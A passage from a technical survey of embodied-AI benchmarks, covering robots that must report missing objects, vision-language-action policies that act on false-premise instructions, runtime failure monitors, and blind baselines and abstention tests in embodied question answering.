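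A strict check also rejects real targets. Shrote and colleagues had their robot photograph a blue office chair, a red stool, an orange cone and a person from 16 viewpoints each. The VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, could accept a target only if it reported a confidence of at least 0.85. It raised no false alarms in 193 images without a visible target, but it rejected the target in 21 of the 63 images that showed one. It recognised the cone every time but missed the chair in 10 of 15 images. With broader descriptions, it accepted 11 of the 21 targets it had missed, but with "find the chair" it also accepted a different chair. The 193 images are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%, since a detector with that rate would have about a one in seven chance of making no errors on 193 independent images.

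Whether such a check helps depends on how often the robot would otherwise stop at the wrong object. Suppose a robot without a check stops at a lookalike in 19% of searches and succeeds in the other 81%. A check that rejects every lookalike, but also a third of real targets, lowers success to 67% if the robot checks each candidate only once. In this example, the check can raise success only if the robot sees rejected targets again from viewpoints where the check accepts them.

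In return visits by Shrote and colleagues, the vision-language model (VLM) rejected a blue chair in plain view on all six looks from each of three places. It also rejected the chair on all six looks after the team removed it, so no rule based on those answers could distinguish the two situations. Counting only looks from clearly different positions didn't help, and neither did showing the VLM an earlier photograph of the target. The team's robot therefore stops driving to a remembered place after a failed check, but it keeps the record and doesn't report that the object has gone.

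### Instructions that name a missing object

A benchmark with a "not found" answer can measure both how often a robot reports finding a target that is absent and how often it reports "not found" when the target is there. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VLN-NF*, built one from an existing set of instructions that name a room and an object, such as "go to the laundry room off the garage and turn off the exhaust fan". They cite a study of human memory in which people gave the wrong location for an object in about one in seven attempts, so a household robot is likely to receive some instructions that send it to the wrong place.

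The team paired each feasible instruction with one that had a false premise. GPT-3.5 replaced the target with a plausible object that was missing from the room's object list, so the laundry room instruction became "sit on the stool". An object detector then searched every panoramic photograph of the room, and if it found the replacement object in any of them, the software tried another. People checked 5% of the pairs and found errors in fewer than 2% of those. Both instructions in a pair share a building, starting point and room, so the answer is hard to guess from anything but the object. The main test has 718 pairs in ten buildings that were not in the training data.

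At each step, the robot moves to a neighbouring viewpoint, stops and names the target it has found, or answers "not found". A simple count of correct answers would reward a robot that said "not found" at the front door half the time. The team's main measure, REV-SPL (Reach–Explore–Verify SPL), is meant to prevent this. It extends SPL (success weighted by path length), a standard navigation score that gives less credit for a success after a detour. For each episode, the score is:

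R × D × C × ℓ / max(p, ℓ) × min(1, p / ℓ)

R is 1 if the robot entered the right room and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. C is the share of the room's objects that came into view. p is the length of the robot's path inside the room, and ℓ is the length of a reference search. REV-SPL is the average over all episodes.

When the instruction mentions a landmark, such as a chair beside the target, the reference search visits the viewpoints from which the original target was visible. Otherwise it moves through the room until it has seen as many of the objects as it can. The last two factors in the score together equal the shorter of the robot's path and the reference path, divided by the longer. If the reference path is ten metres, a robot that walks eight metres, sees 80% of the objects and correctly answers "not found" scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A robot that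 gives the same answer after walking two metres and seeing half of the objects scores 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

The table gives the results in per cent. DUET is a navigation model trained on example routes. The team's system, ROAM, uses a version of DUET to reach the room, and then a language model takes over the search.

| Method | Reached the room | Reached it and answered correctly | Objects seen | REV-SPL |
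|---|---|---|---|---|
| NavGPT | 8.2 | 5.4 | 59.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.4 | 22.0 | 80.9 | 1.5 |
| MapGPT | 30.0 | 14.0 | 63.3 | 3.2 |
| DUET | 53.8 | 33.8 | 69.5 | 4.2 |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6 | 41.4 | 82.8 | 5.6 |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6 | 37.6 | 82.1 | 6.1 |

The best score was 6.1, against 4.2 for DUET, the supervised baseline. These scores are very low, in large part because the formula treats path length strictly. ROAM with GPT-4o reached the room and answered correctly more often than the GPT-3.5 version, but it scored lower because its searches were more than twice as long. The formula can also penalise good behaviour, since a robot that sees the exhaust fan from the doorway and stops well short of the reference length loses most of its credit.

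Once DUET had reached the right room, it correctly judged whether the object was there about 63% of the time, and the two versions of ROAM did so about 64% and 66% of the time. Half of the instructions are feasible, so a robot that always gave the same answer would be right about 50% of the time, and even the best of these systems did only somewhat better than that. They all used language models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

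The robots that received a "not found" option tended to use it too early. Su and colleagues attribute this to how models such as DUET learn, which is by imitating recorded searches. Many different routes through a room are reasonable, and the recordings don't mark when the robot has searched enough. NavGPT and MapGPT didn't learn from such recordings, yet they also searched little, covering about a third of the distance inside the room that ROAM covered with GPT-3.5.

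ROAM tells its language model to keep exploring until it has visited every viewpoint in the room. It still sometimes answered "not found" when the object was there. In 55.7% of these cases, it had failed to reach the right room, so it was reporting on a room it hadn't searched. Another 31.0% came from trouble recognising the object, and 13.3% from poor exploration. ROAM also answers "found" as soon as the detector's score reaches 0.75 in any view, so each extra view adds another chance of a false alarm.

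An absent object in VLN-NF is missing only from the named room and could be elsewhere in the building. The episode ends when the robot answers, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it would then search nearby rooms.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticJevNav*, tested a robot steered by GPT-6 Astra that can report that it did not find the target within the area and time allowed, without claiming that the target is absent. The robot made this report correctly in all ten simulated trials in which it looked for a sofa that might have been removed, and in all five trials with a real robot that looked for a red chair. The real robot reported only after a fixed search time, about 200 seconds into each trial, so the result shows that it didn't mistake anything for a red chair in that time, but not that it could judge when a search was complete. The same robot was less reliable when the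 target was present, and went to a water bucket in two of five trials when asked to go to the larger of two bins.

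## Manipulation policies that act on instructions naming missing objects

A vision-language-action model (VLA) writes no plan, as Section 1 noted, so when it imagines an object, the mistake shows only when the arm moves. By contrast, a navigation robot that mistakes a footstool for a chair produces a report that someone can check, and a planner that imagines a mug names it in the plan. A VLA outputs its movements in short series called action chunks and takes in new images after each chunk.

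Most VLAs also have no way to decline an instruction. Researchers train them on recorded demonstrations in which the robot always carries out the instruction, and some developers also delete the steps in which the arm stands still. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the resulting data contain no examples in which the robot should hold still. *Leap-VLA* (2026) calls the effect of training only on achievable instructions an "achievability prior".

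Jang's team gave six policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks. All six started moving in every episode, and five of them completed one of the tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes.

### How a scene becomes tied to one movement

Most research on this problem uses LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks. In much of LIBERO, each arrangement of objects appears with only one task. If a certain arrangement of bowl, plate and stove always goes with "put the bowl on the plate", a policy can learn the whole movement from the image and ignore the instruction.

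Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Vision Overrides Language* by removing the instruction from three policies. The table shows how often, in per cent, each policy still completed the task.

| Policy | With instruction, all suites | No instruction, all suites | No instruction, Goal suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 10.0 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 3.4 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 10.2 |

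LIBERO's Goal suite is the exception because its ten tasks share one scene. A policy that always performed the same task there would score 10%, which is almost exactly what OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 scored. Earlier work that Jang and colleagues cite found that these two policies repeat one default task when the instruction is empty or gibberish.

Fang's team then asked for a different task that was possible in the same scene, such as picking up an object that had only been in the background during training. Across four sets of such requests, π0.5 followed the instruction in 13.2% of runs and carried out the training task in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT followed the instruction in 0.4% and carried out the training task in 78.6%. When the team removed the familiar object from one set of scenes, the average success rate on the new requests rose from 20% to 40%, so the familiar object had been drawing the arm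 away from the requested task.

A few extra demonstrations can weaken a policy's association between a scene and one task. On a real arm, researchers trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of one task per scene, then tested it on four other tasks. It succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of those tasks, 8 of 40 with one demonstration of each, and 22 of 40 with two. But demonstrations of more tasks don't show the policy what to do when an object is missing.

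### The same task with and without a false premise

Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, made the most detailed study of VLAs whose instructions contradict the scene. They kept the scenes from LIBERO's 40 tasks but changed the instructions so that the robot could no longer satisfy them. Some instructions contradicted themselves, while others named a missing object or destination, relied on a false spatial relation, or asked for something physically impossible. The changes ranged from one conflict in a single-step task to several conflicts spread over a longer one. After automatic and manual checks, 1,413 cases remained. Each came with and without an added prompt to check the instruction's premises, for a total of 2,826 conflict tasks.

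The team ran eight policies on every task from five starting positions. They matched each run with a valid run, in which the same policy started from the same position with the original instruction. They then measured whether the policy completed the original task and compared the two runs' movements in three ways.

The first is target approach, which compares how much closer the gripper came to the original target in the two runs:

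target approach = distance gained in the conflict run / distance gained in the valid run

If the gripper normally closes 38 centimetres of a 40-centimetre gap but only 28 after the instruction changes, the target approach is 74%. The value cannot exceed 100%.

The second is trajectory similarity. Software aligns the two paths in time, finds the average gap d between them, and calculates:

trajectory similarity = exp(−d / 10 cm)

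An average gap of 2 centimetres gives 82%, and one of 10 centimetres gives 37%.

The third is action suppression, the percentage by which the policy's movement commands shrank compared with the valid run. An arm that stayed still would score 100%.

The next table shows the results, in percentages, when the instruction named a missing object and the policy had no prompt to check for missing objects.

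| Policy | Original task completed, valid instruction | Original task completed, missing object | Target approach | Trajectory similarity | Action suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 81.8 | 32.0 | 88.1 | 53.7 | 27.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0 | 79.0 | 94.5 | 78.8 | 4.8 |
| π0 | 92.0 | 66.0 | 93.9 | 65.8 | 7.4 |
| π0-FAST | 77.3 | 45.2 | 90.7 | 57.5 | 10.6 |
| π0.5 | 96.5 | 76.8 | 91.6 | 74.6 | 6.6 |
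| GR00T N1.7 | 93.8 | 78.5 | 94.0 | 74.0 | 8.2 |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.2 | 76.4 | 94.7 | 78.7 | 10.2 |
| UniVLA | 79.8 | 60.2 | 91.9 | 68.4 | 9.5 |

On average, the policies completed the original task in 64.3% of runs when the instruction named a missing object, compared with 89.8% when the instruction was valid. The average was 69.9% for self-contradictory instructions and about 50% for instructions with false spatial relations or impossible actions.

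### Why a failed run is not a refusal

Completing the original task shows that the false premise didn't stop the policy, but failing doesn't prove that it did, because the arm may have reached for the same bowl and dropped it. Hou and colleagues call this "failed persistence". To look for it, they selected the pairs, across all four kinds of conflict, in which the policy succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the changed one.

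In these failed runs, the gripper still made 59% to 74% of its usual approach to the original target, depending on the policy. Movement commands were only 13% to 37% smaller than normal. π0-FAST failed about half of the tasks it could do with a valid instruction, but it still made 74% of its usual approach in those failures.

The team also reports that the first 20 actions of the failed runs resembled the valid ones, with an average similarity of at least 65% for every policy. This is weaker evidence because both runs start from the same point. If 20 normal actions move the gripper steadily over 5 centimetres, an arm that never moved would score about 78% or more. The low action suppression, not this similarity, rules out a general tendency to stop.

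The averages also combine very different runs. In at least a quarter of each policy's failures, the gripper completed about 90% or more of its usual approach, while in others it went elsewhere. Hou and colleagues don't classify individual runs as persistent or abandoned, so they don't report the share of failures in which the policy kept trying.

### The familiar object was still on the table

The unchanged scenes limit what the 64.3% shows. When the instruction named a missing object, the object from the original task was still in its usual place. A policy that picked up that object may never have treated the missing one as present. It may have ignored the noun or taken the familiar object as the closest match. Either would produce the wrong-object error from Section 2, and the benchmark can't distinguish between them. Finding evidence that a policy imagines an object requires removing the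 familiar one. When the familiar object was removed in the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, policies grasped at air where it had been.

In *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) changed single words in the instructions, for example asking for a white bowl when the only bowls were black. In the Goal suite, π0 still completed the original task in 90.2% of runs, π0.5 in 93.8% and OpenVLA-OFT in 97.8%. Fang's team found that the same three kinds of policy completed at most about 10% of runs in that suite with no instruction, so the policies did use the words there. They seem to have used them to choose among familiar tasks, and the unchanged words were enough for that.

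Jang and colleagues similarly concluded from two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T that the instruction determined which task the robot performed but not whether it started. When the instruction described an impossible action with objects that were present, the robots still completed some task in 61% to 73% of episodes.

Some of these responses would be reasonable from a person. Someone asked for the white bowl in a kitchen where the only bowl is black might well bring the black one and mention the difference. A VLA that outputs only movements can't mention the substitution, so the user may not learn of it.

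### Asking the policy to check first

Better prompting helped planners a lot, raising abstention from 18% to 94% in one test, but it mostly failed with VLAs. Hou and colleagues added an instruction to check the task's premises and to hold back if they conflicted. None of the eight policies improved on all the movement measures, and two became much worse at ordinary tasks. The table gives the percentage of runs in which those two completed the original task, with and without the added instruction.

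| Policy | Valid instruction, no check | Valid instruction, check | False premise, no check | False premise, check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7 | 58.5 | 22.5 | 17.1 |
| π0-FAST | 83.4 | 44.6 | 44.8 | 24.0 |

Success on valid instructions fell by 20.2 points for OpenVLA and 38.8 points for π0-FAST. OpenVLA lost about a quarter of its successes on both valid and false-premise instructions, and π0-FAST lost about 46% on both. The prompt made these policies worse overall, with no sign that they treated false premises differently.

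Jang and colleagues put "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction, and it stopped none of their six policies. They tried only one wording. The contrast with planners is likely because developers train VLAs on short commands paired with movements, so a long prompt is unfamiliar and the policy has not learned to link any text to holding still.

### Training on impossible instructions

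The obvious remedy for training data without impossible requests is to add some. Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do What?* with a VLA that can also reply in words. They took demonstrations of simulated tasks such as closing a jar or opening a drawer, 800 per task, and inserted two kinds of false instruction. Plausible ones named an object from a related task, such as "close the blue safe" in a scene with a jar. The robot was supposed to reply that there was no safe and ask whether the user meant the jar. Absurd ones asked the robot to do things such as open an elephant, and it was supposed to say that it couldn't find one and stop.

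In tests on nine tasks, the trained model detected all of the plausible false instructions and nearly all of the absurd ones (97.8% according to the paper's text, 95.6% if the per-task results are averaged). The baseline, trained only on valid instructions, detected none. On valid instructions, the new model succeeded 42.7% of the time and the baseline 38.7%, a difference within the margin of error. The paper's figure for the overall gain in detection is 97.56% in one version and 58.89% in the conference abstract, so the per-task results are a better guide.

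Neither model was good at the tasks, and neither ever closed the jar, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the training would harm a capable policy. The model may also have learned a shortcut. If every jar scene in training is paired with the jar task, the model can reject "safe" because the word doesn't fit the scene's usual instruction, without looking for a safe. A test with both a jar and a safe on the table would show whether the model checks for the object or relies on the shortcut.

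The training examples need to resemble the problem closely. Jang and colleagues trained GR00T to hold still by replacing 15% of the training instructions with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters. In tests with such inputs, the policy never completed a task or touched anything, but the arm stayed in place reliably in only one of three training runs. The policy also still started moving when the instruction named a missing object or an impossible action, so this training apparently didn't teach it to check whether an object was there.

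*Leap-VLA* uses examples closer to the real problem. It pairs recordings from one set of LIBERO scenes with instructions from other sets, keeps only the pairs where the simulator's object list confirms that at least one named object is missing, and labels them with zero movement. This needs no new demonstrations, but the paper describes it as closing only part of the gap.

### Giving the instruction more weight

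Two methods try to strengthen the influence of the instruction without adding such training data. Fang and colleagues calculate two movements for each camera image, one with the instruction (a₁) and one without it (a₀). The difference between them estimates what the words contribute, and the method enlarges it:

action = a₀ + ω × (a₁ − a₀)

Suppose the arm would move 4 centimetres to the right without an instruction, and 3 centimetres right and 1 centimetre forward with one. With ω at 1.5, the value the team used for π0.5, it moves 2.5 centimetres right and 1.5 centimetres forward. Larger values further reduce the arm's tendency to move towards the familiar object, but eventually make its movements inaccurate.

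Using a separately trained vision-only model to supply a₀ raised π0.5's success rate on the new requests from 13.2% to 21.7% and reduced how often it performed the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%. Calculating both movements took about 130 milliseconds per chunk, up from 80. However, all of the requests named objects that were present. If someone asks for a missing mug, the formula amplifies whatever effect the word "mug" has on the movement, but it has no way to stop the arm.

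Jang's team used the same difference to decide whether the robot should start. Their gate compares the first action chunk with the one the policy produces for an empty instruction, and holds the arm still if the two are nearly the same. With five of the six policies, the gate stopped the robot on inputs that described no task. But a request for a missing object can still change the movement, for example by triggering a different familiar task, and the gate would then let the robot proceed.

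Zhang and colleagues instead adjust the model's attention. These VLAs are transformers, which assign attention to each part of their input, and a few parts can draw a large share regardless of their relevance. Without retraining, the method finds these parts, cuts the attention on those within the instruction to 60%, and shares the rest among the other words. The table shows how often, in per cent, the policies completed the original task when the instruction gave the object a false attribute, such as the wrong colour. The last two columns are averages for valid instructions.

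| Policy | Goal suite, before | Goal suite, after | Object suite, before | Object suite, after | Valid, before | Valid, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 90.2 | 46.4 | 93.8 | 88.2 | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| π0.5 | 93.8 | 90.2 | 96.2 | 94.2 | 97.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.8 | 66.4 | 97.8 | 88.4 | 98.0 | 98.5 |

The effect was largest in the Goal suite, where the policies already depended on the words, and small for π0.5 in every suite. On a real arm, π0 with this change no longer put a blue cube in a drawer when the instruction contradicted the scene. Instead, it hovered or closed its gripper on nothing, which the team counts as safe behaviour and as a sign that the policy had detected the inconsistency. Hou and colleagues' results are a reason for caution here, since an arm that closes its gripper on empty space is still attempting a grasp. Zhang's study measured task completion, so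 it doesn't show how often the arm stopped.

### Monitors that watch for failure during movement

A separate program can also monitor the policy as it runs and raise an alarm. The monitor in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) reads the internal values from which the VLA produces each movement. A small neural network turns the sequence so far into a failure score between 0 and 1.

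Park and colleagues had recordings of runs labelled as successes or failures, but no labels for when something went wrong. An earlier detector, SAFE, treated every moment of a failed run as a failure, even if the robot had grasped a carrot correctly and missed only when placing it in the bowl. Park and colleagues instead train the network so that the highest score in a failed run exceeds the highest score in any successful run it is compared with. They also find the point in each failed run where the score rises most sharply, and train the network to raise the average score after that point above the average before it.

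The team sets the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, the method described for maps in Section 4. They use successful runs to choose a threshold that lets at most a chosen share of new successful runs trigger a false alarm, provided that the new runs resemble the earlier ones. The guarantee doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses.

The monitor was up to 11.7 points more accurate than the best earlier detector of the same type. It was also 13.1 points more accurate than a monitor that used a vision-language model, and more than 2,000 times faster. Simpler signals did much worse. Measures of OpenVLA's uncertainty about its actions separated failures from successes with 49% to 51% accuracy on familiar tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

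Park and colleagues designed the monitor for execution failures, such as a poor grasp. It could plausibly catch an arm closing on empty space, because that run would look unlike a successful one. But an arm that smoothly picks up the black bowl after a request for a white one moves just as it does in a successful run. If the training labels record only whether the robot completed the scene's usual task, they mark that run as a success. To catch this mistake, the monitor would need labels that compare the result with the instruction, and its alarm would still come only after the arm had started to move.

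## Answering questions about a home without looking at it

Several studies in Section 6 took away a policy's instruction to see how much it could do from images alone. Researchers have also taken away the images and kept the text, mostly in embodied question answering, a task in which a robot explores a home and answers a question about it, such as what colour the car is. Wu, Jiang and Yang (2019) describe the original version in *Revisiting EmbodiedQA*. The robot starts at a random place without a map, and at each step it can move forward half a metre, turn nine degrees, or stop and answer. In a newer version, the robot doesn't move, and a model answers from a recorded tour.

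A model that has learned which colours cars usually have can often name the car's colour correctly without finding it, but it will be wrong in homes where the car is an unusual colour.

### How to read a blind score

A blind baseline is a model that receives the question but none of the images. Its score means little unless it is compared with chance and with the scores of people and a model that sees the images.

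Suppose a test asks for the colour of the sofa in 100 homes and offers four options. Random guessing scores 25%. If 60 of the sofas are grey, a blind model that always answers "grey" scores 60%. Suppose that a sighted model scores 70% and people score 95%. The images then added 10 points out of a possible 35, or about 29%:

share of the gap closed = (sighted − blind) / (human − blind)

Comparing the sighted model with chance would make it look much better, at 45 points out of 70. The human score also matters because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys, so no model should be expected to reach 100%.

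### The 2018 baselines

The first widely used test, EQA v1, had 8,985 questions about simulated houses. Software wrote them from templates such as "What room is the … located in?". *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) tried a simple method that looked up each test question, or the most similar one, in the training data and gave the most common answer there. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of two agents trained to navigate.

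| Method | Agent starts 10 steps from the object | Agent starts 50 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer overall | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Most common answer to the question | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| PACMAN, a navigating agent | 50.2 | 40.8 |
| NMC, a navigating agent | 53.6 | 44.3 |

The agents beat the lookup method only when they started very close to the object. All but six of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training data, and many had one dominant answer, although the dataset's creators had removed the most lopsided questions. Even a model given the last five images of an ideal route scored only about 56%.

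The lookup method could not have worked on every kind of question. Another question-only model in the same study got 53% of colour questions and 52% of room questions right, but only 9% of questions about what was on, above or next to an object. This last type was rare in training and had more varied answers.

*Shifting the Baseline* (Thomason, Gordon and Bisk, 2018) removed each input in turn from models for embodied question answering (EQA). The models answered questions about homes not in the training data, using images from the ideal route.

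| Input | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Images and question | 64.0 |
| Question only | 48.8 |
| Images only | 44.2 |
| None (most common answer) | 19.8 |

A model given only the images did nearly as well as one given only the question, because the answer was often a prominent colour or the type of room, which it could recognise from the images. The question-only model relied on some answers being more common than others. For example, half of the answers to "What color is the bathtub?" were "grey".

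The same study included IQUAD V1, in which objects are placed at random. There the question-only model scored 41.7%, exactly chance, while the full model scored 88.3%. The question-only score therefore depends heavily on how the test is built. Thomason and colleagues found the same problem in navigation tests and recommended that researchers report results without images and results without language.

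Wu, Jiang and Yang drew a different lesson from the 2018 results. They argued that researchers should measure how much closer the robot came to the object as well as the accuracy of its answers, because a blind agent may answer well while moving at random.

### OpenEQA and current scores

For *OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, 2024), people watched tours of real homes and offices and wrote 1,636 questions, such as where the checkers board is. A model answers all of them from the recorded tours, and for 557 of them, a robot can also explore a simulated copy of the building.

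Answers are free text, so there is no fixed chance level and the blind model provides the floor. GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a person's answer, and the score is:

score = average of (grade − 1) / 4, as a percentage

An answer graded 3 earns half credit, so a score of 33.5 doesn't mean that a third of the answers were right. The grades matched people's grades almost as closely as different people's grades matched each other.

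| Answering model | Recorded tour | Robot explores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, blind | 33.5 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4 with written captions of the images | 43.6 | 38.1 |
| GPT-4V, which sees the images | 49.6 | 41.8 |
| People | 86.8 | 85.1 |

By the formula above, GPT-4V closed about 30% of the gap between the blind model and people on the recorded tours and 13% when the robot explored. These shares are approximate because GPT-4V answered only a subset of 500 questions. The robot's route did not depend on the question, so it collected many irrelevant images. On questions about spatial relations, the sighted models often did no better than the blind ones.

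The sighted models' scores are harder to interpret because some of their answers came from the blind model. Majumdar and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as wrong, and prompting did not get the sighted models to guess, so the team substituted the blind model's answer whenever a sighted model declined. GPT-4 with captions or an object map declined up to 55% of the time, so a large part of its score may come from the blind model. GPT-4V declined at most 12% of the time.

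The rule is a defensible way to compare models, since it gives each at least the credit a guess would earn. But like the object-navigation scoring in Section 5, it gives a robot no extra credit for saying that it hasn't seen the keys.

Scores have risen since 2024. *Hypothesis Graph Refinement* (2026) reports 58.3 on recorded tours, where blind GPT-4 scores 35.5. With exploration, it reports 55.9 on 184 questions, compared with 35.9 for blind GPT-4o. *HIMM* (2026), which gives the robot a memory of past views and of general rules, uses the same grading method and reports a rise from 58.3 to 65.6 with exploration, which is still about 20 points below people. The blind models are old, and a current language model might guess better, so the images may contribute somewhat less than the gaps suggest.

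### Tests with less to guess

Researchers now often check a new test with a blind baseline before using it. *ScoutVLA* (2026), which covers question answering by drones, does this. The reported blind scores on two other recent tests are close to chance.

For *SAW-BENCH*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) recorded 786 videos with smart glasses and wrote 2,071 multiple-choice questions, mostly about the wearer's own position and movement. One type is about the shape of the route the wearer walked. Knowledge of typical homes helps little with such questions.

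| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 27.5 |
| Most frequent answer | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.2, blind | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.2 with a written caption of the video | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.2 with the video | 41.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the video (best model) | 53.9 |
| People | 91.6 |

The blind score was only slightly above chance overall, but it reached 36.6% on route shapes, where chance is 21.4%. Some weaker open models scored lower with the video than GPT-5.2 did without it.

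Besides imagining objects, the models made the opposite mistake of treating unseen objects as absent (see Section 1). When an object came into view late in the video, they tended to conclude that it had not been there earlier, although the camera had been pointing elsewhere.

The Causal Plan benchmark, from *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), is closer to robot planning. Its 1,200 questions use videos of people at work, many in kitchens and factories. Half are multiple-choice with four options, for instance about what must be true before an action can start. The other half need written answers, for instance about how to recover from a mistake.

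Five models without visual input scored between 22% and 26% on the multiple-choice questions, where chance is 25%. Over the whole benchmark, removing the visual input lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 37.0 to 20.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 38.2 to 19.4. GPT-6 Astra scored 43.0 with full input, and human experts scored 87.0.

These models cannot guess the answers, so the 17 to 19 points that the two models lost are a fair measure of how much they used the videos. But when the wrong options are as plausible as the right one, a model's prior neither helps nor misleads it, so the test doesn't show what a model does when its prior strongly favors a wrong answer, as when a robot expects a dishwasher in a kitchen that has none.

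### Why a high blind score does not prove guessing

A high blind score shows that the questions are guessable, but not that a sighted model guessed. In the example of 100 sofas, 60 of them grey, two sighted models could both score 70%. Model A reads the colour correctly 70% of the time, whatever it is. Model B answers "grey" unless the sofa is very obviously another colour.

| | 60 grey sofas | 40 other sofas | All sofas |
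|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Model B | 100% | 25% | 70% |

Both models have the same overall score and the same blind score. Model B's reliance on its prior shows only in its answers about sofas that aren't grey. The experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues in Section 2, which deleted the washing machine from a laundry scene, use the same principle.

*Grounded, or a Good Guesser?* (Shelton, Wingerd and colleagues, 2025) presents PQB-EQA, a test that pairs each question with two scenes that have different answers and offers those two answers as the options. Balancing the answers only across the whole dataset would not stop a model from succeeding without seeing the scenes. If every scene had dogs and none had cats, a test could ask about dogs and cats equally often, making half of the answers "yes", and such a model could still learn to get them all right.

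Paired scenes prevent a model from doing better than chance on average without looking, because the correct answer differs between the two scenes. If a blind model picks the first option with probability q, it is right with probability q in one scene and 1 − q in the other, so its expected accuracy across the pair is 50% whatever q is. Blind GPT-4o scored 50.7%. It scored 82.7% when it also received screenshots from people who had walked through the scene to find the answer.

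The design also puts a lower limit on how often the model used the images. Suppose that it used them for a share a of its answers and was always right when it did. The rest of its answers would average 50%:

a + (1 − a) / 2 = 0.827, so a ≈ 0.65

GPT-4o must have used the screenshots for at least about 65% of its answers, and for more if it sometimes misread them. The scenes come from the video game Minecraft, however. Shelton and colleagues also don't score the more typical scene of each pair separately, so the result doesn't show how often the model gave the typical answer where that answer was false.

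A robot can also get the same score as its model gets without images, even if the robot didn't guess in the same way. In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen3-VL-4B control a robot in simulated houses and asked 800 questions about things along a set route. The robot never reached its target in 200 runs and travelled about one metre on average. It still answered 45.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.4% for the same model without images and 33.0% for chance. With images from the correct route, the model scored 57.4%.

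The robot's images changed many answers, but the gains and losses cancelled out overall. The robot scored lower than the blind model on whether an object existed (40.7% against 57.5%) and higher on whether an object had gone from view by the end of the route (61.8% against 36.3%). The blind model's prompt also named the room that held the target, an advantage most blind baselines lack.

Garg and colleagues also found a shortcut in the results where the model was given images. For questions about how many rooms the route passed through, the model received a set of selected images, and in 69 of 116 cases the number of images equaled the number of rooms. A program that only counted the images, ignoring their content, would have scored 59.5%, not far below the model's 68.1%.

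Some researchers now score the evidence along with the answer. *EviSeek* (2026), for example, reports accuracy weighted by how well the images support each answer. With such a measure, a correct guess about a room the robot never entered should earn little credit.

### Questions that the home cannot answer

All of these tests assume every question has an answer. For *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people to watch videos of indoor spaces and write questions for a robot. Of the 500 questions, 32.4% were ambiguous or lacked information the robot would need.

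The team then built AbstainEQA, which combines 1,636 answerable questions from OpenEQA with 1,636 that a robot should decline. Some of these have a false premise, such as asking what material the teddy bear on the bed is made of when there is no teddy bear. Others depend on information that the images don't contain, such as who put a vase on the table. The rest would require physical action, could refer to several objects, or ask about matters of taste. The table shows how often, in per cent, models declined the questions they should have.

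| Model | All five types | False premise | Information not available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 22.2 | 13.2 | 51.9 |
| GPT-4o | 32.1 | 10.9 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.8 | 39.7 | 86.3 |
| People | 91.2 | 94.2 | 99.1 |

False premises were much harder for the models than missing information. When asked about a teddy bear that wasn't there, most models usually described one. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but the mostly newer planners in the RoboAbstention tests in Section 2 also accepted, on average, more than half of the requests for missing objects. Reasoning before answering didn't help here either, and it lowered the largest Qwen3-VL model's rate of correct refusals from 31.3% to 21.7%.

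Unlike RoboAbstention, AbstainEQA includes answerable questions, so it can measure whether a more cautious prompt makes a model decline questions it should answer. When told that it could decline, Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 75.9% of the unanswerable questions, up from 28.6%. But the share of its refusals that were correct fell from 76.9% to 56.8%. Since the two kinds of question are equally common, these figures imply that the model wrongly declined about 58% of the answerable questions, up from about 9%. Its overall accuracy at deciding when to decline stayed near 60%. With the most detailed prompt, a robot that explored before answering declined nearly everything and was right about half the time. The model was small, and a stronger one might handle the same prompt better.

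After fine-tuning, the 7B model correctly decided whether a question could be answered in 86.5% of cases, but a version fine-tuned on the text alone did equally well. A simple classifier that only weighted the words in each question reached 85.9%. Questions containing words such as "who" or "design" were usually unanswerable, so a program could sort them without seeing the home.

AbstainEQA's refusals can therefore be guessed, much as EQA v1's answers could. Here there is also evidence that the trained model guessed. Its accuracy barely changed when the team randomised its images, and it gave the same reply to the same question in different homes. A better test would ask about the teddy bear's material in two homes, one with a teddy bear on the bed and one without.

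## Simulated homes with typical layouts, and what their scores measure

A model can answer many questions about a home without seeing it by guessing common answers. Navigation and manipulation tests have the same weakness when objects are in their usual places. How predictable those places are depends on how developers make the simulated scenes.

### Where the furniture comes from

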